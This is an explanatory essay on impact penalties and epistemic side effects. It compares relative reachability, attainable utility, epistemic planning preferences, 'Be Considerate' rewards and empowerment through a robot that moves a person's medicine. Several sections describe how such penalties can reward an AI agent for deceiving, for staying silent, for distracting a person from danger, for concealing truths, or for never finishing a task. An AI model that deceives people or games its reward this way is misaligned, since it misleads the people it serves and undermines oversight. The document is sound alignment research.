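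### The kitchen again, with beliefs

The kitchen is small enough to ignore these costs. It has one fact, one person and two belief values, and the discount factor is still 0.9 with inaction as the baseline. Suppose the robot moves the medicine to the right and says nothing, so that the state is (right, left). Taking the four states in the order (left, left), (right, left), (left, right), (right, right), the penalty is

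$$d_{RR} = \tfrac14\big[\max(1-0.9,0)+\max(0.9-1,0)+\max(0.9-0.81,0)+\max(0.81-0.9,0)\big]$$

The terms are 0.1, 0, 0.09 and 0. They add up to 0.19, and a quarter of that is 0.0475. If the robot also tells her about the move, the state is (right, right) and the penalty is

$$d_{RR} = \tfrac14\big[\max(1-0.81,0)+\max(0.9-0.9,0)+\max(0.9-0.9,0)+\max(0.81-1,0)\big]$$

Here the terms are 0.19, 0, 0 and 0, so the penalty is again 0.0475. The penalties are equal even though the person will look in the wrong cupboard in one case and find her medicine in the other. The formula measures what the robot can still bring about, and the robot can move the medicine and change her mind equally well from either state.

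Adding the variable raises the penalty for leaving the medicine alone and lying about it from 0, in the model with cupboards only, to 0.0475. But the robot still has a slight reason to keep quiet about a move. Future-task reward gives the same 0.0475 in both cases. Attainable utility, with one reward per state given once on arrival, gives 0.095 in both.

A simpler penalty, which counts the variables that differ from the baseline, does worse because it penalizes honesty. The penalty is 1 if the robot moves the medicine in silence and 2 if it tells her. Klassen and colleagues include such a count among their planning methods and warn that it is not designed to identify which changes are bad.

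### A better persuader pays less

Now suppose that the medicine stays on the left for good, so that only her belief can change. There are two states, one in which she is right and one in which she is wrong, and γ is 1. Before the robot speaks it can bring about either, so both have reachability 1. Then it tells her that the medicine is on the right. If nothing it says afterwards can change her mind, the state in which she is right has become unreachable, and the penalty is

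$$d_{RR} = \tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0.5$$

If the robot can talk her out of the false belief, both states are still reachable and the penalty is 0. If she will listen to only one correction and believes it with probability *p*, the state in which she is right has reachability *p* and the penalty is (1 − *p*)/2. The penalty for the lie is then 0.1 when *p* is 0.8 and 0.4 when *p* is 0.2.

A more persuasive robot gets a smaller penalty for deceiving someone, so the people who trust it most get the least protection. The inaction rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues do not fix this, because the robot could still correct the false belief after any period of doing nothing.

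### Weights over states

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, 1/|S|. This is harmless in a grid world where the squares are much alike, but with beliefs in the state, the weight of a change depends on how finely the designer divides the beliefs. For example, a vase that is whole or broken and a person's belief with three possible values give six states. Without discounting, a robot that permanently breaks the vase makes three of the six states unreachable, and the penalty is 0.5. If it instead permanently fixes her opinion on some trivial matter, four of the six become unreachable and the penalty is 0.67. If the designer records her confidence in steps of a tenth from 0 to 1, the same influence on her makes 20 of 22 states unreachable, and the penalty rises to 0.91.

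Krakovna and colleagues anticipated unequal weights for another reason: people often value the reachability of some states much more than others. They suggested learning the weights from human feedback. Giving more weight to states in which the person is right, an obvious choice in the kitchen, makes the penalty for silence smaller than the penalty for honesty. Write *w* for the weight of each state, with L and R for left and right. The penalty is then 0.1·*w*(L,L) + 0.09·*w*(L,R) for moving the medicine in silence, and 0.19·*w*(L,L) for moving it and telling her. Honesty has the smaller penalty only if *w*(L,R) is greater than *w*(L,L), so a state in which she is deceived has to count for more than the starting state, in which nothing is wrong. If the designer gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the two states in which she is right and 0 to the others, the penalty is 0.05 for silence and 0.095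 for honesty.

Better weights of this sort will not solve the problem, because they set how much it matters that the robot can still reach a given state. An honest robot is two steps from the starting state, while a silent one is one step away. The designer needs a term that depends on whether she is currently mistaken.

### Scoring beliefs directly

Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, provide such terms for automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. An epistemic preference is a condition on what agents believe that a plan should meet if possible but does not have to. Each has a numerical weight, and the best plan is the one that reaches the goal with the highest total weight of satisfied preferences. They define four general types, for any person and any simple statement. All of them are from the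 point of view of the planning agent, here the robot:

- **Truth**: the statement is true and the person believes it.
- **Misconception**: the statement is false and the person believes it.
- **Oblivious**: the person considers the statement possible.
- **Conscious**: the person believes the statement, whether or not it is true.

The weights can be negative. A negative weight on misconceptions gives the kitchen robot a reason to tell her that it moved the medicine, if the weight is larger in magnitude than what the robot loses by spending a step to do so. A skilled liar and a clumsy one receive the same penalty if both succeed, because the score does not depend on what the robot could do later.

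To find plans, Klassen and colleagues use Muise and colleagues' method to turn each belief statement into an ordinary variable. They then convert the preferences into action costs, so that an existing planner can search for the lowest-cost plan. They prove that an optimal plan for the converted problem is also optimal for the original.

They tested this on two puzzles. In Corridor, an agent with a secret walks around and makes announcements, true or false, which everyone nearby believes. In Grapevine, each person has a secret and can move and make announcements, and people reject whatever contradicts their own beliefs. For each type in turn, the program generated a preference with weight 1 for every person and nearly every statement. The table gives some of the results. Its last four columns give the number of preferences that the plan satisfied.

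| Problem | Actions, goal only | Actions, truth preferences | Truth | Misconception | Oblivious | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 3 people | 5 | 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Corridor, 7 people | 5 | 8 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Grapevine, 4 people, 2 goals | 4 | 11 | 15 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 26 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Grapevine, 8 people, 2 goals | 4 | 19 | 63 of 128 | 51 of 128 | 118 of 128 | 40 of 128 |
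| Grapevine, 8 people, 8 goals | 7 | 32 | 60 of 128 | 52 of 128 | 112 of 128 | 28 of 128 |

The totals are closer to the maximum than they look. The preferences come in opposite pairs, one for a statement and one for its negation, and nobody can correctly believe both. For every type except oblivious, at most half can therefore be satisfied. Someone who is unsure satisfies both oblivious preferences in a pair. The 63 true beliefs in the fourth row are one short of the maximum. Some other plans were not optimal because the planner had only 30 seconds to search. With more time, it satisfied more than the 40 conscious preferences reported in the same row.

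A higher number in the misconception column means the planner did better, because the weight was positive and it was looking for plans that left as many people as possible with false beliefs. In the fourth row it created 51 misconceptions. The same software will therefore protect people's beliefs or corrupt them, depending on the sign of the weight. Producing true beliefs also took extra actions. With two goals and eight people, the plan grew from 4 actions to 19 because the planner had to spread secrets that the goal did not require.

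These are small problems with only one level of belief. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales poorly with deeper nesting, though they expect many useful preferences to be shallow. The definition of a misconception also causes difficulty, because the score counts one only if the robot believes that a statement is false and that the person thinks it is true. A robot that has not looked in the cupboard has no belief about where the medicine is, so it is not penalized for leaving her with a wrong one. Penalizing misconceptions could therefore make a robot slower to find things out. A robot that was wrong about her beliefs would also correct mistakes she had not made.

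### Weights and human values

In those experiments, a true belief about one secret was worth as much as a true belief about any other. In a real kitchen, someone has to decide what each belief is worth, because a mistake about the medicine matters more than a mistake about the teaspoons, and some true beliefs are unwelcome. Klassen and colleagues give two examples of unwelcome true beliefs. One is learning about your own surprise birthday party. In the other, a man who doesn't know there is a pandemic stays at home because he thinks the mall is closed. If his virtual assistant corrects him, he may go there and catch the disease.

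In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said that an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. She gave Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may mind if the water was some special kind but not if it was ordinary, and the measure cannot distinguish the two cases without information about what people care about. Krakovna suggested that this information could enter through how the designer represents the world, through the weights on the options, or both.

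She raised the objection that if the designer has to learn human preferences anyway, designing a penalty may be no easier than teaching the agent human values in full. She was not certain, but thought that a separate term for low impact might make the reward function easier to interpret. That seems right for a short list of weighted beliefs, which a patient or a nurse could read and correct, but less so for weights that a neural network has learned over millions of states.

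Unlike in the bucket case, the robot can find a mistaken belief without any information about human values, by looking in the cupboard. But it needs that information to decide how much the mistake matters and which truths to tell her.

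## Counting the options a person loses

How much a mistake matters depends on what the person who makes it loses, and none of the three measures includes that loss. They track the robot's prospects, so in the kitchen it received the same penalty for silence as for honesty. The most important change is to replace the robot's prospects with the person's and keep the rest of the formula.

Let *g* stand for something the person might want and *w(g)* for the weight the designer gives it. The penalty becomes

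$$d_H(s; s') = \sum_g w(g)\,\max\big(V^H_g(s') - V^H_g(s),\ 0\big)$$

where $V^H_g(s)$ is the value of state *s* to the person *H* if she wants *g*. This is a truncated difference, so the robot gains nothing by leaving her better off than the baseline would have.

### What she could get and what she will get

The designer can compute $V^H_g$ in two ways. The **best possible value** assumes that the person knows the whole state and chooses perfectly, as in the usual definition of an optimal policy. The **actual value** is based on the policy she follows, which can depend only on her beliefs.

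In the kitchen, she wants her medicine and first opens the cupboard where she believes it is. Each cupboard she opens counts as one step, so the value is 0.9 to the power of the number of cupboards she opens to find the medicine, or 0 if she never finds it.

| What the robot does | Best possible value | Actual value if she tries both cupboards | Actual value if she gives up after one |
|---|---|---|---|
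| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Moves the medicine in silence | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Leaves the medicine and lies about it | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Moves the medicine and tells her | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The silent move reduces her actual value by 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 if she goes on to the other cupboard, and by 0.9 if she decides she has run out. The lie causes the same loss. If the robot tells her about the move, she loses nothing. When the formula uses the person's actual value, a large enough β gives the robot a reason to speak, which no β could do before.

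With the best possible value, the loss is 0 in every row, because a person with full knowledge goes straight to the right cupboard whatever anyone has told her. A designer can easily use this value by mistake, because standard reinforcement learning methods compute optimal values. If the designer gives such a method the full state as input, the simulated person will know what is in every closed cupboard.

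The best possible value does reflect physical losses. If the robot throws the medicine away, the best possible value and the actual value both fall to 0. A designer can also calculate the best possible value without predicting what the person will do, whereas calculating the actual value depends entirely on that prediction. A designer who expects her to check both cupboards will underestimate the harm tenfold if she gives up after the first.

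### Impact as a change in what someone can get

Alex Turner, lead author on the attainable utility papers, has argued that impact is not really about the state of the world. In a series of illustrated posts, he looked for what makes an event feel like a big deal. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters to commuters who are late and to hardly anyone else. An exploding sun would matter to almost anyone on Earth, whatever they wanted from life, but not to an alien near a distant star. Impact also depends on what people expect. People who had grown up expecting the sun to explode would be amazed to learn that it won't, while everyone else already assumes it won't.

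Turner answers in the next post, *Attainable Utility Theory* (Turner, 2019), that people feel an impact when they change their minds about how well they can get what they want. In the discussion under the post, a reader raised the case of a taxi driver who hears a passenger's address. The driver's plans for the next half hour change completely, but if all destinations are equally good to him, Turner does not count this as impact. He accepted that how much someone's plans change is legitimate to study, but said it was not what he meant by impact. Likewise, when the person in the kitchen learns that her medicine has moved, her belief changes but her prospects don't, so the loss of 0 agrees with Turner's account.

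*World State Is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (Turner, 2019) argues against Turner's own earlier proposal that impact is closely related to changes in what objects are, as when a vase becomes a heap of shards. He gave himself three minutes to list counterexamples, including losing your keys, being locked in a room, losing much of your memory of past events, and taking a pill that makes you think murder is acceptable.

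Two of these changes, the memory loss and the pill, happen in a person's mind. Memory loss removes no physical option. The keys are still in the drawer, and a policy with full knowledge would fetch them, so the person's best possible value stays the same while her actual value falls. The pill also leaves her best possible value unchanged, but its effect on her actual value depends on which preferences the designer uses. She will now do things she would have found appalling, which is a large loss by her old preferences but no loss by her new ones. A penalty on lost options therefore needs a separate rule for options that a person no longer wants.

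Turner's phrasing also suggests the person's own estimate of how well she can do, which a designer might mistake for actual value. A reader of the post on world states warned that an agent built to protect this estimate would have a reason to deceive, because anything that makes people believe they are doing well keeps the estimate high. The reader's example was someone who believes in ghosts and wants them to be happy. Turner agreed and added a worse case, in which a person is about to drive off a cliff and will realize it if she keeps thinking. Realizing it would lower her estimate, so the agent distracts her.

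The same thing happens in the kitchen if the bottle turns out to be empty. If the robot says nothing, the person still expects to find medicine, and her estimate stays at 0.9. If the robot tells her, her estimate drops to 0 and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.9 for being honest, even though she could now go to the pharmacy. If the penalty uses actual value instead, telling her is the better option, because she can then make that trip. Her estimate can also miss harm that has already happened. Turner remarked that when a maze's exit becomes unreachable, it feels like a setback only to someone who understands the maze well enough to notice.

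Turner concluded that the formalism was not yet good enough to use as an explicit objective. He thought an agent should instead avoid behaviour that catastrophically disempowers people, without trying to compute what each person can attain. Another reader objected, as Krakovna also discussed, that an agent able to measure impact on people would already have to understand their values. A third reader answered that errors are less dangerous in a penalty than in the main objective. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal with all its ability may cause a catastrophe, but a slightly wrong list of goals to protect would probably still protect most of what matters.

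That answer seems right for the list of goals, because a designer unsure whether the person wants tablets or syrup can include both with little downside. It is less reassuring for the model of her behaviour, where one wrong assumption, that she always checks the second cupboard, would leave nine tenths of the loss uncounted.

### A reward for leaving others well placed

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, gave a learning agent a reward based on other people's prospects. Their running example is a kitchen that university students share. The agent cooks first, and somebody else uses the room once it has finished. The agent cannot direct the others or bargain with them. It has a set of value functions that the next user might have, with a probability P(V) for each. The set can cover several people or several guesses about one person. The reward is

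$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases}\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

Here *r₁* is the reward for the agent's own task, and a terminal state is one in which the agent has finished. The two α's, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's task and the others' prospects count. Alamdari and colleagues tried three definitions of *F*:

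- **Expected value**, the sum of P(V)·V(s′), rewards the agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm.
- **Worst case**, the lowest V(s′) among the value functions with a positive probability, directs the agent's attention to whoever would come off worst.
- **Capped value**, the sum of P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state, gives no credit for improvements.

Maximising the capped value is equivalent to minimising the penalty from the start of this section, with the starting state as the baseline. This is because each term min(V(s′), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) minus the person's loss, and the agent cannot change V(s₀). In a deterministic environment without discounting, future-task reward with the same baseline is the special case in which every V is one of the agent's own optimal value functions.

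In the experiments, Alamdari and colleagues compared the expected-value reward to no bonus and to a bonus based on the agent's own future ability, similar to that of Krakovna and colleagues. The table shows the extra steps each cook needed, with the acting agent first and the next agent second.

| Bonus | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
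| Agent's own future ability | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next agent's expected value | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the agent without a bonus leaves the fridge open and spoils the remaining food. Either bonus makes it close the door, because both cooks need the same thing. The two bonuses lead to different behaviour when the cooks differ. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy, so the kitchen needs a two-step disinfection instead of a one-step clean. An agent that imagines itself coming back does the one-step clean, which would be enough for itself. In Salt, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, where it could easily reach it again, but the shorter cook needs an extra step. In Cookies, the agent has no use for the oven but preheats it, which saves the next cook two steps.

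The choice of *F* matters when there are several people. Alamdari and colleagues set up a room where six agents, each with its own door, want to play with the same doll. With the expected-value bonus, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case bonus, it shortens the distance for whoever is farthest away. With the capped bonus, it puts the doll back where it was, because moving it anywhere else would leave agent 6 worse off. An agent that cares about its own future ability drops the doll by its own door, and one with no bonus takes it away.

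The agent's behavior also depends on α₂, the coefficient for how much it cares about others. In one experiment, set in a small world of workshops, a first agent needs the only key to a factory and a second agent needs it afterwards. With α₂ at 0, the first agent leaves with the key. Just above 0, it returns the key, which greatly benefits the second agent and loses the first little or no reward. At higher settings, it also carries extra materials to the factory for the second agent, but it loses more reward than the second agent gains, so their average reward falls. When each person has a separate coefficient, caring about one can harm another. An agent that cares a great deal about the owner of a garden gives up 50 in reward to fence it off, and a third agent then has to walk the long way round.

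Another version replaces value functions with skills. For each skill, the designer lists the states from which someone could start using it, and the agent earns more when more skills remain available. In one example, five agents may need a key that opens a mail room, but they do not all have access to the same rooms. When α₂ is 1, the acting agent leaves the key where 40% of them can reach it. That share rises to 80% when α₂ is 5 and to 100% when α₂ is 25.

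Someone misled but physically free would not count as having lost anything in these experiments, because the environments are fully observable and the others have no beliefs that could be wrong. The skills version has the same gap if the designer lists starting states in physical terms, because a person can start looking for her medicine whatever she believes. The formula itself can cover such cases. The value functions in *Be Considerate* need not be optimal, unlike those in future-task reward, so a designer who has added beliefs to the state can use the actual value for a person who acts on those beliefs. The value function over observation histories in *Epistemic Side Effects* is of this kind. With such a value function, the penalty for the lie in the kitchen is 0.09 or 0.9.

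The timing of the bonus removes the advantage that a persuasive robot had under the robot-centred penalty, because the bonus depends on the state in which the agent stops, and by then the agent has either corrected the lie or left it uncorrected.

This timing creates a different problem, because an agent can avoid a bad final score by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with the expected-value bonus, every optimal policy finishes if there is no discounting, every step of the agent's own task has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. Under these conditions, never finishing would give a total reward of minus infinity. Outside them, an agent that has misled someone might gain by delaying the end of its task.

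Many assistants have no final state, and people act on what they hear while the assistant is still running. An earlier version of the paper, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), has a formula for agents that act at the same time. At every step, the acting agent receives its own reward plus a weighted share of the rewards that the others probably received. In the kitchen, the robot would gain when the person takes her medicine at noon and would not gain if she opens the wrong cupboard. For this, the designer needs the person's reward function rather than her value function, and her policy has to stay fixed. A fixed policy can still send her to a different cupboard when her belief changes.

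The 2021 version also points out that, under the capped reward, an agent may still cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. A robot could mislead someone about one cupboard and save her as many steps elsewhere in the same errand as she lost, and her value would not change. The later version adds that a wrong set of value functions may produce harmful behaviour, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. If one person's values run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, the coefficients have to correct for this, and there is no obvious way to choose them.

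### Blocked goals and broken plans

In automated planning, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith, Muise and Xu, 2022) defines two kinds of harm that a plan can do to another agent, a distinction close to the one between best possible and actual value. A **goal side effect** occurs when the other agent could have achieved a goal before the plan but cannot afterwards. A **policy side effect** occurs when the other agent's policy would have reached the goal before the plan but no longer does. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect, since no policy can reach an unreachable goal, but a policy can fail while the goal is still reachable.

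The paper's example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it cuts the animals off from all three. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it chooses them well, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to take a different route than it planned. The truck's plan then has one goal side effect, the unreachable wood, and two policy side effects.

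Klassen and colleagues found such plans with a conversion to action costs, in which every goal or policy that fails adds a cost. They later used the same kind of conversion for epistemic preferences. A weight on each goal can stand for the probability that somebody will pursue it, or for the importance of leaving people free to choose it even if they probably won't.

They also tested a planner that changes as few facts as possible. In the truck problem, it cut the number of changed facts from 17 to 13, but the animals still lost all three goals. In seven of the 12 test problems, ordinary plans left all the other agents' goals achievable but broke 26 of the 34 policies. Plans chosen to protect policies broke only six. All the methods for avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

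These agents' policies failed because something was physically in the way, not because the agents were mistaken. The definitions also apply when a person has a false belief. If the robot moves the medicine without telling her, she can still get it by opening the right-hand cupboard, so there is no goal side effect. But her policy is to open the cupboard where she believes the medicine is, and to give up if it isn't there. That policy used to succeed and now fails. This is a loss only under the definition based on her policy.

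The software would need some adjustment because it builds each policy from a single plan, such as "open the left cupboard and take the medicine", and the policy covers only the states in which the remaining steps of the plan still work. Once the medicine is on the right, the plan fails whether or not the robot has told her, so the robot would get no credit for telling her. The formal definition allows a policy to be any rule from states to actions, including "open the cupboard where she believes the medicine is". That policy no longer fails once the robot tells her where the medicine is.

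Both definitions give yes-or-no answers. If she goes on to the second cupboard, her policy still reaches the goal, so the loss of 0.09 disappears. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a measure of quality, such as action costs, could capture cases where the other agent still succeeds but less well. They also list limits that matter for applying the method to conversation. The method protects only what others can do immediately after the plan, and the others do not act while the robot does. A robot that protects a chosen set of goals may also disrupt goals outside that set.

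### Empowerment

The methods so far require the designer to say what people might want. Du and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid this when training an assistant to help a human achieve a goal. They rewarded the assistant based on an estimate of the human's empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of a person's ability to control the state. According to Alamdari and colleagues, this sometimes worked better than inferring the human's goal and helping with it.

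Empowerment is the most information that a person's choice of actions can carry about the resulting state. In a deterministic environment, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states she can bring about within a set number of steps. If she can open one of two cupboards, and only one holds her medicine, she can end up with the medicine or without it, so she has one bit of empowerment. If the robot locked both cupboards, she would have none.

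Alamdari and colleagues object that features nobody wants to control may affect such a measure. Ten switches that each turn on a useless lamp give a person 2¹⁰ combinations, or ten bits, so an assistant that installed them would raise her score far more than one that unlocked the medicine.

A false belief does not change the number of available outcomes. After the robot moves the medicine without telling her, one cupboard still gets her the medicine and the other doesn't, so her empowerment is still one bit. The calculation takes the maximum over all the ways she might choose, whether or not she knows which action leads where. Like her best possible value, her empowerment does not fall when she is misled but remains physically free.

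Replacing the maximum with her real behaviour does not help. She always opens the cupboard where she believes the medicine is, so her choice carries no information and the measure is zero both before and after the robot deceives her.

The designer could instead measure how much an observer learns about what the person ends up with by knowing her goal. Suppose that the second cupboard holds her glasses, that she is equally likely to want either item, and that she opens one cupboard and takes what is there. While her beliefs are true, she always gets what she wanted, so her goal determines the result and the measure is one bit. If the robot swaps the two items without telling her, she always gets the one she did not want, but her goal still determines the result and the measure is still one bit. To detect the deception, the designer has to compare what she wanted with what she got, which requires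 the list of goals that empowerment was meant to replace.

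## The kitchen experiments on false beliefs

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, used a simulated kitchen to compare what a person wants with what she gets. They first described the work in a workshop paper, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022), and then in the 2023 paper from which earlier sections take the term "epistemic side effect". A robot cooks a meal and leaves, then a person comes in to do her own task. The robot's reward depends partly on how well she will manage, given that she cannot see everything it changed.

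### False beliefs, ignorance and harmful truths

Klassen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of epistemic side effect that can do harm. The first is a false belief. An AI system can create one by saying something untrue, by doing something that an onlooker misinterprets, or by changing the world without someone's knowledge, as with the cake in the fridge. The second is ignorance, as when a robot tidies a room and puts things where their owner would not know to look. The third is a true belief that leads to harm, as with the man who learns that the mall is open during a pandemic. This belief harms him only because he also wrongly believes that going there is safe.

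A remark can cause harm without being a lie. In a 2023 talk on the work by Klassen and colleagues, McIlraith described a driver who is told to turn right, assumes the speaker has checked for cyclists, then turns and kills one. She argued that such effects on beliefs may be more dangerous than physical effects because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs.

Changing a person's beliefs can be bad in itself, or bad because of what the person then does. The method in the kitchen experiments covers only the second kind of harm. It measures that harm as a drop in the reward the person can expect, which requires assigning a value to her situation.

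### Why a state has no single value

To compute the usual value *V(s)*, a program needs to know what the person will do in state *s*, and for someone who sees everything her policy supplies the answer. Someone who cannot see inside cupboards chooses by her history *h*, the sequence of things she has done and observed. The probability that she takes action *a* in state *s* is therefore a sum over the histories she might have:

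$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_{h} \Pr(h \mid s)\,\pi(a; h)$$

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, showed that the term Pr(*h* | *s*) generally has no meaning. A model of this kind defines a state and a history at each step, so the probability of the history at step 5 given the state at step 5 is well defined. But *V(s)* mentions no step, and the sum includes histories of every length. Histories of different lengths occur at different steps, so no single random variable covers them all. Pr(*a* | *s*) depends on Pr(*h* | *s*), and *V(s)* depends on Pr(*a* | *s*), so these are generally undefined too.

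In the two-cupboard example, suppose the state records only where the medicine is. The medicine is now on the right, but the person expected it on the left. The value is 0.9 if the robot has told her about the move, because she opens one cupboard, and 0.81 if it hasn't, because she opens two. A single value for "medicine on the right" would have to average the two, with weights that depend on how often the robot tells people things, which is what the robot is still learning. Baisero and Amato point out that attaching a time step to the value makes it well defined, but it would still be an average over people who know about the move and people who don't.

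Their remedy is a value that takes both inputs. *V(h, s)* is the expected reward from state *s* for someone whose history is *h*:

$$V(h,s) = \sum_a \pi(a; h)\, Q(h, s, a)$$

The average of *V(h, s)* over the states that are possible given her history is *V(h)*, the value of her situation judged from her own observations alone. An impact penalty needs both *h* and *s* as inputs. A value based only on the physical state misses a lie, as the cupboards-only model did, and *V(h)* alone misses a silent move, because the move does not change her history.

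Baisero and Amato studied how to train agents, not side effects, but their results illustrate the point. In one of their tasks, an agent at a fork must choose between heaven and hell, and it can first visit a priest to learn which way heaven is. A network trained to estimate *V(s)* gave the same estimate whether or not the agent had visited the priest. Across eight tasks, with 20 runs of each method, training with *V(s)* was competitive in only one. Training with *V(h, s)* matched or beat the alternatives in all eight, and it was the only method that learned to solve either version of the heaven-and-hell task.

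### The robot's reward

Klassen and colleagues put this value into the earlier reward for people who see everything, in which the agent receives a bonus when it finishes. The robot has full sight of the kitchen, and the person does not. The robot's reward is

$$r' = \begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is not terminal}\\ \alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s_{t+1})\big] & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

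where *r* is the reward for its own task and *P* gives the probability of each value function that the person might have. Here *h* is what she observed while the robot was working. It depends on everything the robot did in front of her, so the bonus depends on the whole sequence of states and actions and not only on the last one. If she saw none of it, *h* is empty and the last step is enough.

The 2022 paper suggests a way to build *P*. The designer samples from a set of reward functions that the person might have and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy for each that relies only on what the person could observe. The robot can then estimate the value functions by simulating her. This assumes that the robot knows what she can see and that she has equivalent actions available. The simulated person has also been trained to do well, and a real one may be less thorough.

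As written, the formula also pays the robot for leaving her better off than it found her. To restrict it to avoiding harm, Klassen and colleagues suggest replacing the expected value in the bonus with

$$\min\big(\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}[V(h,s_{t+1})],\ \mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}[V(\langle\rangle,s_0)]\big)$$

where *s₀* is the initial state and ⟨⟩ the empty history. Suppose the person in the two-cupboard kitchen starts out mistaken, thinking that the medicine is on the right when it is on the left. Her value is 0.81. If the robot corrects her, it rises to 0.9, but the capped bonus still uses 0.81. The robot gains nothing by telling her, and if telling her takes a step, it won't.

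This cap applies to the average over guesses about what she wants, whereas the cap in the earlier reward applies to each guess separately. The difference matters when the robot is unsure. Suppose it rearranges a kitchen so that she loses three steps if she wants dishes and gains three if she wants utensils, and it considers the two equally likely. The gain and loss cancel in the average, so capping the average gives no loss. Capping each guess separately removes the gain but keeps the loss, which gives an expected loss of 1.5 steps.

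### Five experiments

The simulated kitchen is a small grid with a corner cupboard, a right-hand cupboard, an oven and a fridge. The person and the robot can each move in four directions, open and close doors, pick things up, put them down and cook. Each action reduces its agent's reward by 1. The person cannot see into closed cupboards and does not observe what the robot does. Her policy is fixed, and the robot learns its own.

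Klassen and colleagues compared their method with two others. The plain robot has only its own task reward. The full-sight robot has the bonus but computes it as though the person could see everything, so it mistakenly uses her best possible value instead of her actual value.

In experiments A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both to cook and may leave each in either cupboard afterwards. The person wants either the utensils or the dishes, and the robot considers these equally likely. She expects both to be where they started. In A she wants the dishes and in B the utensils, and in both experiments she tries the other cupboard if the first is wrong. In C she wants the dishes but gives up after one cupboard, and the robot does not know that she will.

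In D the floor is wet. The person cannot see this, but she can see a "Wet Floor" sign in the middle of the kitchen, which falls if the robot drives over it. She loses 10 if she slips. In E she only needs the fridge, but the right-hand cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves that cupboard open, she sees the food, but not that it has expired, and eats it. She then loses 3 for the extra time and 5 for getting sick.

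The table gives her extra loss under each method, and what the proposed method cost the robot.

| Experiment | Plain robot | Full-sight robot | Proposed method | Robot's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants dishes, checks both cupboards | −7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B: wants utensils, checks both | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| C: wants dishes, checks one | −∞ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D: wet floor | −10 | −10 | 0 | 2 |
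| E: expired food | −8 | −8 | 0 | 1 |

The plain robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. In C the person never finds the dishes, so the result there is minus infinity. The full-sight robot puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, which would save steps for someone who knew it was there. This does no harm in A and C only because the dishes started in that cupboard. If the person in C had wanted the utensils, she would have opened the corner cupboard, found nothing and given up. In D, the full-sight robot drives over the sign because the person it imagines can see the water for herself.

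With the proposed method, the robot puts both items back where they came from, drives around the sign and closes the cupboard. How much it gives up for her depends on the weights, which were 1 for its own reward and 4.01 for hers, with no discounting. In A to C, leaving everything in the corner would add 7 steps for her if she wants the dishes and none if she wants the utensils, an expected loss of 3.5. Putting things back takes the robot 4 steps. With equal weights, it would have left the dishes in the wrong cupboard.

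The zero in C depended on the trip being short. The robot still believed that she would check both cupboards, so it calculated her expected loss as 3.5, when it was actually infinite. It returned the dishes because the trip took 4 steps, which is less than 3.5 × 4.01, or about 14. If the trip had taken 15 steps, the robot would have scored better by leaving everything in the corner, and she would have gone without. But her expected loss would have been infinite, and the robot would have made a trip of any length, if the designer had given even a 1% probability to a person who gives up after one cupboard. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the designer thought to include that person in the list.

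E raises a different worry because the robot prevents harm by keeping a true fact from her, and it has no action for telling her that the food has expired. This is harmless here, but the bonus would favour concealment whenever the robot predicts that she will respond badly to the truth. The 2022 paper acknowledges the risk, giving the example of a news app that hides bad news to avoid upsetting its readers, and adds that someone could adapt the technique to damage people's beliefs on purpose.

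### What the experiments leave out

The person sees nothing of the robot's work, so her history is empty when her turn comes. In all five experiments, the bonus therefore depends only on the kitchen's final state and her fixed expectations, and the *h* in *V(h, s)* never varies with what the robot does. The experiments cover covert changes, a missing warning and an open door, but not spoken lies or misread actions, which are two of the three ways of creating a false belief that Klassen and colleagues list. Testing those would require a robot that remembers what she has observed, because its reward would depend on her observations.

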